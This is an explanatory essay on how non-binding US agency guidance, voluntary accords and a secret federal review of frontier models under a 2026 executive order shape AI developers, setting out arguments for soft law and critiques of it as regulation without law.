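# How non-binding agency guidance steers frontier AI

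## What agency guidance is and who writes it for frontier AI

Agency guidance is the usual American term for a document in which a government agency explains how it interprets the law, or makes recommendations, without creating a legal duty. It can take the form of letters, frameworks, recommended practices, or pages of questions and answers. Companies often take guidance into account even though they don't have to. The US government has relied on such documents for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described federal AI policy as consisting largely of voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with companies, and powers that agencies already had.

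A recent example came out on 24 November 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, asked for public comments by 22 February on draft SP 2400-801. The draft comes from CAISSI, NIST's centre for AI testing and standards. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies have written in place of "AI" since September 2026.) Uplift is the extra ability a person gets from using a model. To measure it, an evaluator typically gives two groups the same task, lets only one use the model, and compares the results. These tests matter most for dangerous tasks. If novices with a model get much further towards making a pathogen than novices without one, the developer has a reason to hold the model back or add safeguards. A badly designed test could miss the effect or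 show one that doesn't exist.

Ignoring the draft has no direct legal consequence for a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. NIST cannot fine the developer, stop its next release or demand an explanation, and the final version will give NIST no more power than the draft does. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a companion document NIST released in January 2026, openly describes its aim as the "voluntary adoption" of better testing practices. Any other consequence has to come from somebody else, perhaps a customer who writes the practices into a contract, or officials in another agency who have power over the developer and remember who cooperated.

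### Rules, interpretations and statements of policy

The distinction between guidance and binding regulation goes back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency issues a binding regulation, which lawyers call a legislative rule, under power given to it by Congress. Such a rule has the force of law and can put new obligations on people, so the Act normally requires the agency to publish a proposed version, invite written comments from the public, consider them, and issue the final rule with an explanation that answers the serious objections. This process, called notice and comment, often takes more than a year.

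The Commerce Department's export bureau proposed a legally binding rule for frontier AI in September 2024. It would have required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The bureau had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based.

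The Act exempts guidance from this procedure at 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(A), which covers "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy". Congress defined neither term. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a student note in the *Yale Law Journal*, takes its working definitions from the Attorney General's 1947 manual. An agency uses an interpretive rule to tell the public how it interprets the statutes and regulations it administers. It uses a policy statement to announce in advance how it plans to use a discretionary power, for example which violations it plans to pursue first.

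An agency's label does not determine whether a document is a policy statement or an interpretation. In May 2025 the export bureau published what it called a policy statement on advanced chips used to train AI models. Much of the text explains when existing rules may already require a licence, for instance where a seller knows that the customer will train a model for a military-intelligence user in China. That explanation looks more like interpretation under the 1947 definitions.

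Both are exempt because neither is supposed to change anybody's obligations. A firm's duties come from statutes and regulations, so an agency that wants to punish a firm must prove that it breached one of these, not merely that it departed from the guidance. A federal appeals court said in 1974 that when an agency acts on a policy it has announced in a policy statement, it must defend the policy "as if the policy statement had never been issued". Courts sometimes set aside a guidance document because they find that it is really a legislative rule, though they have had trouble saying when it is one. Courts have also broadly come to accept that interpretive rules can sometimes bind, which fits slightly awkwardly with the reason for exempting them.

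Agencies can issue guidance faster and in greater volume than regulations, and with much less accountability. This ease is the main attraction of guidance for a field like AI and also the main complaint against it. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, guidance makes up the vast majority of what federal regulators produce.

NIST accepted comments on the uplift draft for 90 days and on the January draft for 60. This resembles rulemaking, but the Act required neither comment period. NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback on the January draft, and no procedural rule requires it to respond to comments. By contrast, if an agency fails to address a serious objection to a legislative rule, a court may strike the rule down.

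NIST's recommended practices also don't fit neatly into the 1946 scheme. NIST administers no statute that regulates AI developers, so it has no such law to interpret and no enforcement policy to announce. Because it only makes recommendations, its documents are at the mild end of soft law, the wider class of non-binding instruments that includes guidance, voluntary frameworks, codes of practice and companies' own commitments.

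### What the documents look like, and whom they bind

The simplest form of agency guidance is a letter. In July 2025 the Department of Education sent a "Dear Colleague" letter to schools and other recipients of federal grants, explaining that they could spend the money on AI tutoring and teaching materials if they met the existing conditions. The department was interpreting rules already in place and gave no new permission.

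Agencies also give guidance in smaller pieces, by answering frequently asked questions. In October 2022, Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and limited what Americans could do to help advanced chip factories there. Its export bureau then posted answers to exporters' questions on its website. In one answer, the bureau said the limits on Americans did not cover clerical work such as arranging shipments. This mattered a great deal to companies with American office staff in Shanghai, but the bureau could have changed the answer by editing the page.

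Bank regulators write guidance for banks and for the examiners who inspect them, often as a supervisory letter, sometimes with a longer document attached. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business. It has sixteen components, including data governance, testing, internal audit and the risks of outside vendors, along with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The vendor component would affect frontier developers, since a bank that rents a model will want answers from the company that made it.

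A framework like this puts no new legal duty on a bank, but it may well bind the examiner. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* uses staff manuals, court filings and interviews to compare three agencies, which handle employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at all three believed that guidance has to bind frontline staff for the agency to treat people consistently. None of the three regulates banks, so the finding applies to the OCC only by analogy. But if the OCC's managers think the same way, an examiner will work through the sixteen components whatever the bank believes about its legal position, and a sensible bank will have its answers ready.

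Companies make voluntary commitments themselves, usually with officials present. On 29 September 2026, the day of a White House summit, technology executives signed an accord on AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported the accord as separate from the order that the president signed. The vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Deadline's report, as summarised in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the accord as "morally binding". If the accord is only morally binding, companies are legally free to withdraw from it.

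An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials have to obey it, but a private company doesn't unless a statute separately gives the president power over what the company does. The order signed on the day of the accord applies only to agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in official documents. Companies can keep using whatever term they like. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that the order also left existing legal definitions of AI alone for the time being, so a statute that covered "artificial intelligence" in August still covered the same systems in October. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two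 months later, even though the order binds them.

The new vocabulary is easy to misread. AI developers, as Giella notes, typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in federal documents it now means AI in general, including the software banks use to flag suspicious card payments.

In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the president ordered agencies to complete tasks by set deadlines and asked developers to let the government examine certain new models before release. As written, the order allowed developers to refuse.

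The is-informed letter is binding, and so is not guidance, although it looks like the mildest document here. In it, the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export. A company that disregards the letter commits an export violation and faces penalties. In August 2022, Commerce notified the chip designer Nvidia in this way that it could no longer ship its A100 and H100 chips, then the leading hardware for training AI models, to China without a licence. The general regulation followed about six weeks later. Commerce could skip notice and comment for that as well, because Congress had largely exempted export controls from the procedure in 2018.

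### The agencies

Frontier developers deal mainly with the following federal bodies.

| Body | What it does on AI | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, in the Commerce Department | Publishes measurement methods, standards work and voluntary frameworks | Nothing from developers |
| CAISSI, inside NIST | Tests frontier models and drafts practices for evaluating them | Nothing; it sees unreleased models by agreement |
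| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export bureau | Writes and enforces export controls, and explains them in FAQs and policy statements | Licences for exports, through general rules or is-informed letters |
| Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office | Tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI | Agencies' compliance; developers meet its policies as contract terms |
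| National Security Agency (NSA) | Leads the classified cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing from developers under that order |
| Bank regulators (the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | Examine how banks use AI | Changes at a bank; developers feel it mostly as the bank's suppliers |

CAISSI's writing bears most directly on frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI for a time, and it has worked on similar documents under each name. In the AI Safety Institute period, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until March 2025 on a second draft about managing misuse risk, the risk that somebody deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, charged the centre with developing guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems,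 according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. That page announces a list of testing practices from a network of government bodies whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The January 2026 draft on benchmarks came next, with more voluntary guidelines promised for other kinds of evaluation, and the draft on uplift followed.

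CAISI depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. NIST says the January draft reflects the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models alongside leading American AI organisations. That experience probably makes its advice about testing better. But when a developer later follows the advice, it is hard to know whether the advice changed the developer's practice or just described it.

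The government bodies that write the most about testing frontier models can't compel companies to do anything. But one of them, NIST, is in the same department as the export bureau, which can block a sale outright. A lever is a power or benefit that gives companies something to lose by ignoring guidance, and the government has many over AI companies, including export orders, federal contracts and approvals. It has also used compulsion. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how the episode affects industry compliance. Finding out whether a particular CAISI request has a lever behind it usually takes evidence beyond the request itself.

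### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known American AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which predates CAISI. NIST published it in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 statute. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals as well as frontier laboratories.

NIST sorts AI risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk, what policies staff follow and how employees raise concerns. Map covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might hurt. Measure covers testing for the risks identified and tracking them over time. Manage covers deciding what to do about those risks, which can include not going ahead with the system, and planning for when something goes wrong. NIST lists more specific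 outcomes under each function, many of which require an organisation to have a process and document that it followed it. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document that applies the framework to generative AI.

Chen (2026), in *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*, presents the framework's four functions as a structured path for catching risks before frontier models reach production. That is a fair description of the process, and the framework does make developers more likely to look for risks. It has much less influence on what they decide, because NIST sets no level of acceptable risk and leaves each organisation to choose its own. A developer could map a danger, measure it carefully, judge it tolerable and release the model, while another with a lower tolerance could do the same work and hold the same model back, and both would be following the framework.

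The framework is still current. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, lists the framework under its old name, along with a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure. NIST last revised the page the day after the September 2026 renaming order.

### Three positions and six questions

Most people who argue about such guidance hold one of three positions. Some think guidance suits a technology that changes faster than agencies can write rules. Others object that guidance backed by threats lets officials regulate without a law from Congress or a rule that has gone through notice and comment. A third group thinks guidance is too weak for powerful AI and only statutes are strong enough.

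Much of the disagreement is about facts, including why companies follow documents that don't bind them. The defenders of guidance have a good case if companies find the advice useful, but critics who call it regulation without law have a better one if companies are afraid of what an agency might do to them. The 2026 arrangement for federal review of new models is the natural test, since it was voluntary by its terms but people dispute whether it was in practice. Advocates of statutes also ask whether guidance has changed how developers build and test their models or has mostly recorded existing habits. Another question is how much force guidance may gain when laws and contracts refer to it, because a company can't easily ignore a recommendation it must follow to keep a contract. It also matters whether a company that objects to guidance can get a court to hear it, and how much guidance survives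 a change of administration, since an agency that can issue it without much procedure can usually withdraw it the same way.

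## The case that guidance suits a fast-moving technology

People who defend guidance mostly agree with its critics that it is a weak instrument. They prefer it because they think a binding rule written too early does more damage, and an agency that waits for certainty will act too late. Wu (2011) made the boldest case for this view, more than a decade before today's frontier models. *Agency Threats* defends the practice of warning an industry about its conduct instead of making a rule or bringing a case, which most legal writers treated as an abuse.

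### Wu's defence of warnings

Wu, a law professor at Columbia, was writing about an agency facing a new product or business model that nobody understands well yet. *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Brito 2014), a hostile reply, quotes the core of his argument. Without warnings, the agency can only make law or "ignore the area altogether". Any law it makes is "likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts", and lawsuits may leave the industry unsure of its position for years. If the agency stays out, companies settle on their norms and business models with no public input. A warning lets the agency tell companies its concerns while they can still change course. A company that disagrees can carry on and see whether the agency acts, and the agency can usually retract the warning if its concerns prove misplaced.

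In one of Wu's examples, the Federal Trade Commission suspected that shops were selling rayon clothes as bamboo, and in January 2010 it wrote to 78 retailers threatening action against mislabelling. Brito complains that the letter showed no evidence against the shops that received it. Wu thought warnings were especially useful in this situation, because a letter can stop a practice before the agency has the facts it needs for enforcement.

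Wu put limits on the argument. Informal procedures are "much harder to justify" in a settled industry, where the relevant facts are easier to find. Agencies also shouldn't use warnings to get around explicit limits that Congress has placed on their power. By warnings, Wu meant those about something a company is doing or plans to do. "Mere policy guidelines, studies, reports" don't count, which excludes most of what NIST writes for frontier developers. The export bureau's May 2025 statement on AI chips is much closer to a warning in Wu's sense, since it told sellers when existing rules might already require a licence.

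Brito thinks agencies have options besides making law and staying silent. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin a rulemaking and later drop it. Officials who don't know enough to write a good rule also don't know enough to make a good threat. Wu's case therefore depends on mistaken warnings doing less harm than mistaken rules. That seems right for a testing recommendation that a developer can drop when it proves useless. It is much less clear for one that the developer follows to protect a government contract, because the mistake may then do about as much harm as it would in a regulation.

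### Soft law and the pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has applied similar reasoning to AI. He writes about the "pacing problem", in which a technology can affect society before governments have time to pass laws protecting people. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions about nanotechnology fifteen years earlier, when some participants insisted that only binding law would do. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. He adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, calling soft law perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Soft law is available before legislation passes, and governments can experiment with it, abandon what fails and use it across borders.

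Marchant's own research shows why the praise is so faint. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant compiled 634 AI soft-law programmes and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones had a credible indirect means of enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. Stem cell research has both, and its top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed standards, so scientists who ignore the standards lose publications. Marchant also warns that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. This is a serious limit for frontier AI, where the most expensive recommendation is usually to delay or withhold a model.

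In their 2018 article *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Skees and Thierer saw "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" for a great many emerging technologies. They concluded that soft law would become the norm "for better or worse" and suggested ways to restrain its risks.

Hagemann's shorter account, American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, focuses on what officials know. Agencies organise themselves around problems they have seen before, and a new technology has no track record for them to learn from. Hagemann argues that they do better to work out practices jointly with companies, researchers and advocates. Hagemann's example is the Department of Transportation's guidance on self-driving cars, which the department developed through workshops and meetings of this kind.

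Thierer was less positive about an earlier version of the same guidance. In Technology Liberation Front's *DOT’s Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016), Thierer complained that the department kept calling its recommendations voluntary while hinting that it might make them mandatory. Thierer expected such regimes to be "almost hopelessly arbitrary" but still preferred them to older ones that require companies to get permission before trying something new. Wu wants warnings so that the public has some say in a young industry, while Thierer tolerates them because they leave companies freer than licensing would. The two could therefore easily disagree about whether a particular piece of guidance had worked.

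Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, published in 2020, adds that AI has too many uses for agencies to write and enforce rules for all of them. It reserves binding regulation for uses, such as self-driving cars, where failures do great harm to people and products develop about as slowly as rules do. Frontier models, which people worry about most, could also do great harm if they fail, but they change quickly, so it's unclear whether they should have binding rules under the Brookings test.

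### Years for a rule, weeks for a model

Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reported a finding by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, that an economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years for those that began with an advance notice, which asks for the public's views before there is a proposal. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had earlier found an average of about four years across sixteen rules, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO's sample was small, but its average is roughly in line with Public Citizen's figures.

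Developers release frontier models much faster than agencies make major rules, which typically take 2.5 years. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent period in which developers released six models in three months (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). At that pace, they would release about 60 models in the time it takes to make one major rule. Chilson's figure covers several companies during what may have been a busy period, so any one company releases models less often. But even a developer that released a model every six months would release five in 2.5 years.

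How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it requires. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release wouldn't go out of date with each new model, but a list of required tests or a numerical threshold might. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 used a computation threshold, so it could have missed a developer that reached the same capability with less computation. Brookings suggests that regulation should handle general matters such as transparency, and that experts closer to the technology should work out the detail through soft law. The speed of change is a much better argument for that division of labour than for having no binding rules.

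Mistakes also last longer in a rule than in guidance. To repeal a legislative rule, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again, whereas it can replace a recommendation by posting a new version. But agencies don't always update their guidance. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) examined the Food and Drug Administration's informal approach to computerised medical devices, then about twenty-five years old. The approach fitted Wu's model well, but it became outdated as computing was transformed. Cortez contrasts this with the Federal Communications Commission, which began with informal warnings about the internet and soon turned them into binding regulations. He would allow warnings only as a short first step towards such regulations, because a weak default can be hard to change until a disaster revives interest in regulation.

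Guidance can also be slow to write. NIST took about two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework after Congress asked for it. If the pace Chilson describes holds, developers will release another six models before the comment period on the uplift draft closes.

Some binding rules are fast. Brito points out that the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip advance comment in emergencies, and they do use the exception. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and agencies issued 128 of them, about 11 per cent, without first publishing a proposal. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten such rules a year. A quick rule on frontier AI would therefore be unusual but not unheard of.

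NIST's lack of legal power to make rules for AI developers is a bigger obstacle than slow procedure. The export bureau can bind companies quickly, so slow procedure is a poor reason for it to rely on guidance, though uncertainty about the technology may still be a good one.

### The case applied in 2026

In May 2026, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote about a leaked draft of what became Executive Order 14409. The draft let a developer ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one above a classified threshold that the NSA would help set. The developer could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" early access, so that they could find and patch security holes before the model's release. The draft expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

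They conceded that even this had drawbacks. A developer that took part in a 90-day review would release its model later than a rival that didn't. Officials could favour some companies when they chose trusted partners, especially if the benchmark was secret. It was also unclear whether CAISI had the resources to review everything. If developers submitted six models every three months and each review lasted 90 days, CAISI would have about six under review at any time. According to Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the signed order allows companies to submit models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, which would reduce the number under review to about two.

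Frazier and Rozenshtein judged the costs "worth bearing" because they expected the alternative to be worse. Without a settled process, they expected the government to get access to models anyway, through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. They also expected a serious AI-enabled cyberattack eventually, and thought a White House with no plan would respond with indiscriminate regulation. On this reasoning, a company that dislikes regulation should welcome mild review now. The argument rests on a political forecast, which the speed of AI development does little to prove. They did not think voluntary review was enough, and looked to Congress for a stable policy.

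Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, reaches a similar position for different reasons. Liu argues that soft law gets companies used to cooperating and builds technical knowledge among regulators, who will need it to write sensible statutes. Liu calls the order "a good place to start" but "a poor place to stop".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave a qualified welcome to the September accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to the plan, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono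 had argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws. The two positions are compatible because a voluntary accord can't override state laws, so companies that want one national standard still need Congress. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued for more government involvement on different grounds, saying the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

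### Access to officials and access to results

Flexible arrangements tend to favour people who can get an official on the phone. The title of Frazier and Rozenshtein's article refers to one such call, from the former White House adviser David Sacks to the president, which helped stop the order's planned signing in May. A large developer has staff in Washington who can argue over the wording of a draft or the choice of trusted partners, while a small one may learn about both from the news.

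Hagemann proposes opening the process. The American Action Forum piece draws on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. CAISI's requests for comments provide a small part of this, since anyone can respond. The review of unreleased models provides almost none of it, and probably couldn't provide much while the threshold is classified. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) more modestly suggests making routine communications between regulators and companies more transparent. Officials could, for instance, publish which companies they met and how they chose their partners without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses. Frazier and Rozenshtein would add that favouritism is likely to be worse when there is no formal process.

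The early testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed secrecy, which also weakens the claim that regulators learn from companies that cooperate. Liu accepts that voluntary standards can offer little transparency about how they are made or whether companies follow them. If test results stay private, outside researchers can't check whether a recommended test catches the danger it is meant for, and a bad recommendation may stay in place for a long time.

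A defender can reply that officials still learn, even if nobody else does, and that some of what they learn reaches the public as draft testing practices. This is a fair answer about methods, since an outside researcher can read the uplift draft and object to its experimental design. But the draft doesn't show how any company's model performed. Marchant's stem cell example also supports the critics. The journals can enforce the standards only because authors have to show that they complied.

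*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) raises another problem with patient learning, which is that a young industry consolidates and gains political influence while regulators gather information. By the time they can justify a rule, the industry is strong enough to block it. The article proposes letting agencies impose moratoria on risky technologies while they run experiments, which few defenders of guidance would accept. Wu's argument implies a milder limit, because warnings become harder to justify as an industry settles and the facts become clearer. Once an agency has learned what it needed from the companies, it no longer has its best reason for not making a rule.

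## The case that guidance backed by threats is regulation without law

An agency may prefer guidance even when it knows enough to make a rule. Critics say officials escape the limits on rulemaking when they call a document voluntary and then punish companies that ignore it. Conservative and libertarian groups have complained for years about guidance in general. Since June 2026, a more mixed group has complained more narrowly that officials decide the fate of individual AI models on terms they won't publish.

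### The complaint about guidance in general

Federal agencies have issued a vast amount of guidance, and it is hard to find. Caruso (2026), in *How agencies make law without making law*, puts the total at more than 107,000 documents in summer 2022, up from about 73,000 in autumn 2020. The earlier count followed a presidential order, since reversed, that made agencies list their guidance online, so some of the growth may be old documents that agencies were late to list. Even the lower figure is far more than any company could read. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called this material "regulatory dark matter".

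Caruso writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that represented Richard Schok, who ran a pipe business called Flowline Alaska. The company bought 455 acres in the town of North Pole so it could expand. The Army Corps of Engineers then declared 200 of those acres, which were permafrost, protected waters under the Clean Water Act. The Corps relied on a guidance document called the Alaska Supplement. Schok argued that the document couldn't override a 1987 national manual, which the foundation believes ruled out ever treating permafrost as a wetland. Schok lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

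This is the losing side's account, but it shows how non-binding guidance can stop a business. A statute already gave the Corps power over the land, and the Corps used the guidance to decide how far that power reached. NIST has no comparable power over AI developers, so the complaint applies poorly to its testing drafts. It applies much better to the export bureau, because a company that ignores the bureau's reading of the rules may end up without a licence. Agencies can apply similar pressure through funding. Caruso's other examples include a Federal Highway Administration update that added equity requirements to a grant programme for electric-vehicle infrastructure, though the statute contained none.

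Caruso wants agencies to put guidance through notice and comment whenever it works as a binding rule, and to send it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That statute lets Congress cancel a rule and stops the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. The foundation would also require both chambers to approve significant regulations before they took effect. Caruso also proposes publishing all guidance, which would put little burden on agencies, but the other remedies would bring back the delays that guidance avoids.

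### The complaint about secret review of AI models

In August 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that usually favors regulation, accused the administration of licensing AI models without a law. The White House had just finished the framework for reviewing new models under Executive Order 14409 and had decided not to publish it. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

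On this argument, the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The president's order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

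It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president having sole, secret control over such valuable products. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and leave out the Democrats, and the public might never know. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but early access to a frontier model is very valuable and somebody has to choose who gets it.

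The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials who can hold up a developer's revenue might use that power to demand concessions. Those demands may start with safety and later extend to what a model is allowed to say.

Adam Thierer had tolerated the guidance on driverless cars, but in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) he called the model reviews a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said that nobody knew what a developer must do to get approval, and that the administration didn't seem to know either. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". These last two criticisms came before officials finished the framework, which may have fixed the problem, but outsiders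 have no way to check.

David Sacks, a Trump ally whose call to the president helped stop the planned signing in May, attacked the restrictions. A year earlier the president had promised to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and Sacks warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). He put the American lead over China at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If a 30-day review delayed every release by a month, the lead in released models would shrink by about a month in total, not by a month per release, provided developers kept working during the reviews. That is a real loss, but smaller than Sacks's warning suggests, though an open-ended delay would shrink the lead further.

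The Center for American Progress would accept some restrictions if Congress authorised them and courts could review them, while Sacks mostly objects to the restrictions themselves. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### The argument in four premises

The case against secret model review comes down to four claims:

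1. No statute lets the executive branch decide when a developer may release a frontier model.
2. The terms of the review are not public.
3. The government punishes companies that refuse.
4. No court reviews what officials decide.

The claims about statutes and courts are legal, while those about publication and punishment are factual.

The president's order cites no statutory authority for the review. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory permit system would need such authority, and predicts that courts would quickly block one. But the government doesn't generally need a statute to ask for something a company is free to refuse. The lack of a statute therefore matters most if companies can't safely refuse, which is a question of fact.

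The order against Anthropic is a different case, because the government did claim a legal power for it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed on 1 September to get the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, says the order rested on an export-control authority that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. The objection to that order is that officials stretched a power. They may also have a legal theory for the review. The records they are withholding include a draft of the executive order from May, and their list of the records mentions a discussion of legal authorities involving the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

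**Unpublished terms.** This is the best supported of the four claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. One of the exemptions that officials claimed for the seven-page document protects classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, according to which the White House acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified.

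Officials briefed the largest developers in August, so those developers know more about the framework than the public does. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments.

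The claim of **punishment** is much harder to establish. Commerce acted against Anthropic seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so it can't have been punishing the company for refusing to join, though the action may still have frightened other developers. The Center for American Progress also points to the administration's long fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. A federal judge who blocked an earlier government ban on Anthropic's Claude wrote that the measures "appear designed to punish" the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. That ruling makes retaliation elsewhere more believable, but it was about a different dispute. And if the security worry about Mythos was genuine, which the think tank accepts is possible, the export order is weak evidence of punishment.

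Just Security suggests that the biggest companies may not need to be threatened, because they can use the review to share in the government's authority and keep competitors out. If so, the main problem with the framework is favouritism, and a company could join willingly while its smaller rivals had good reason to complain.

The ruling on the Claude ban shows that a court can stop a formal government measure when the company sues, so the claim that there is no court review is too broad. Protect Democracy puts the point more carefully, writing that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." A developer that agrees to delay a launch has no order to challenge and probably doesn't want a fight with the officials who will review its next model. A startup that officials leave off the list of trusted partners may never learn why. The framework seems to consist mostly of requests and selections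 like these, which are the decisions least likely to reach a judge.

### Security as a reason for secrecy

Officials can reasonably reply that some dangers can't wait for Congress. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power companies, few people would want the government to do nothing until a bill passed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the administration's stated aim as balancing American leadership in AI with concern about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

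TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that the White House also argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that some security tests could contain classified information. Publishing the tests could show attackers which weaknesses the government is looking for and help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that laboratories might try to "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation.

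The critics mostly accept this. Protect Democracy excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds from its request and asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups, including the Center for American Progress, the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but they still demand the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

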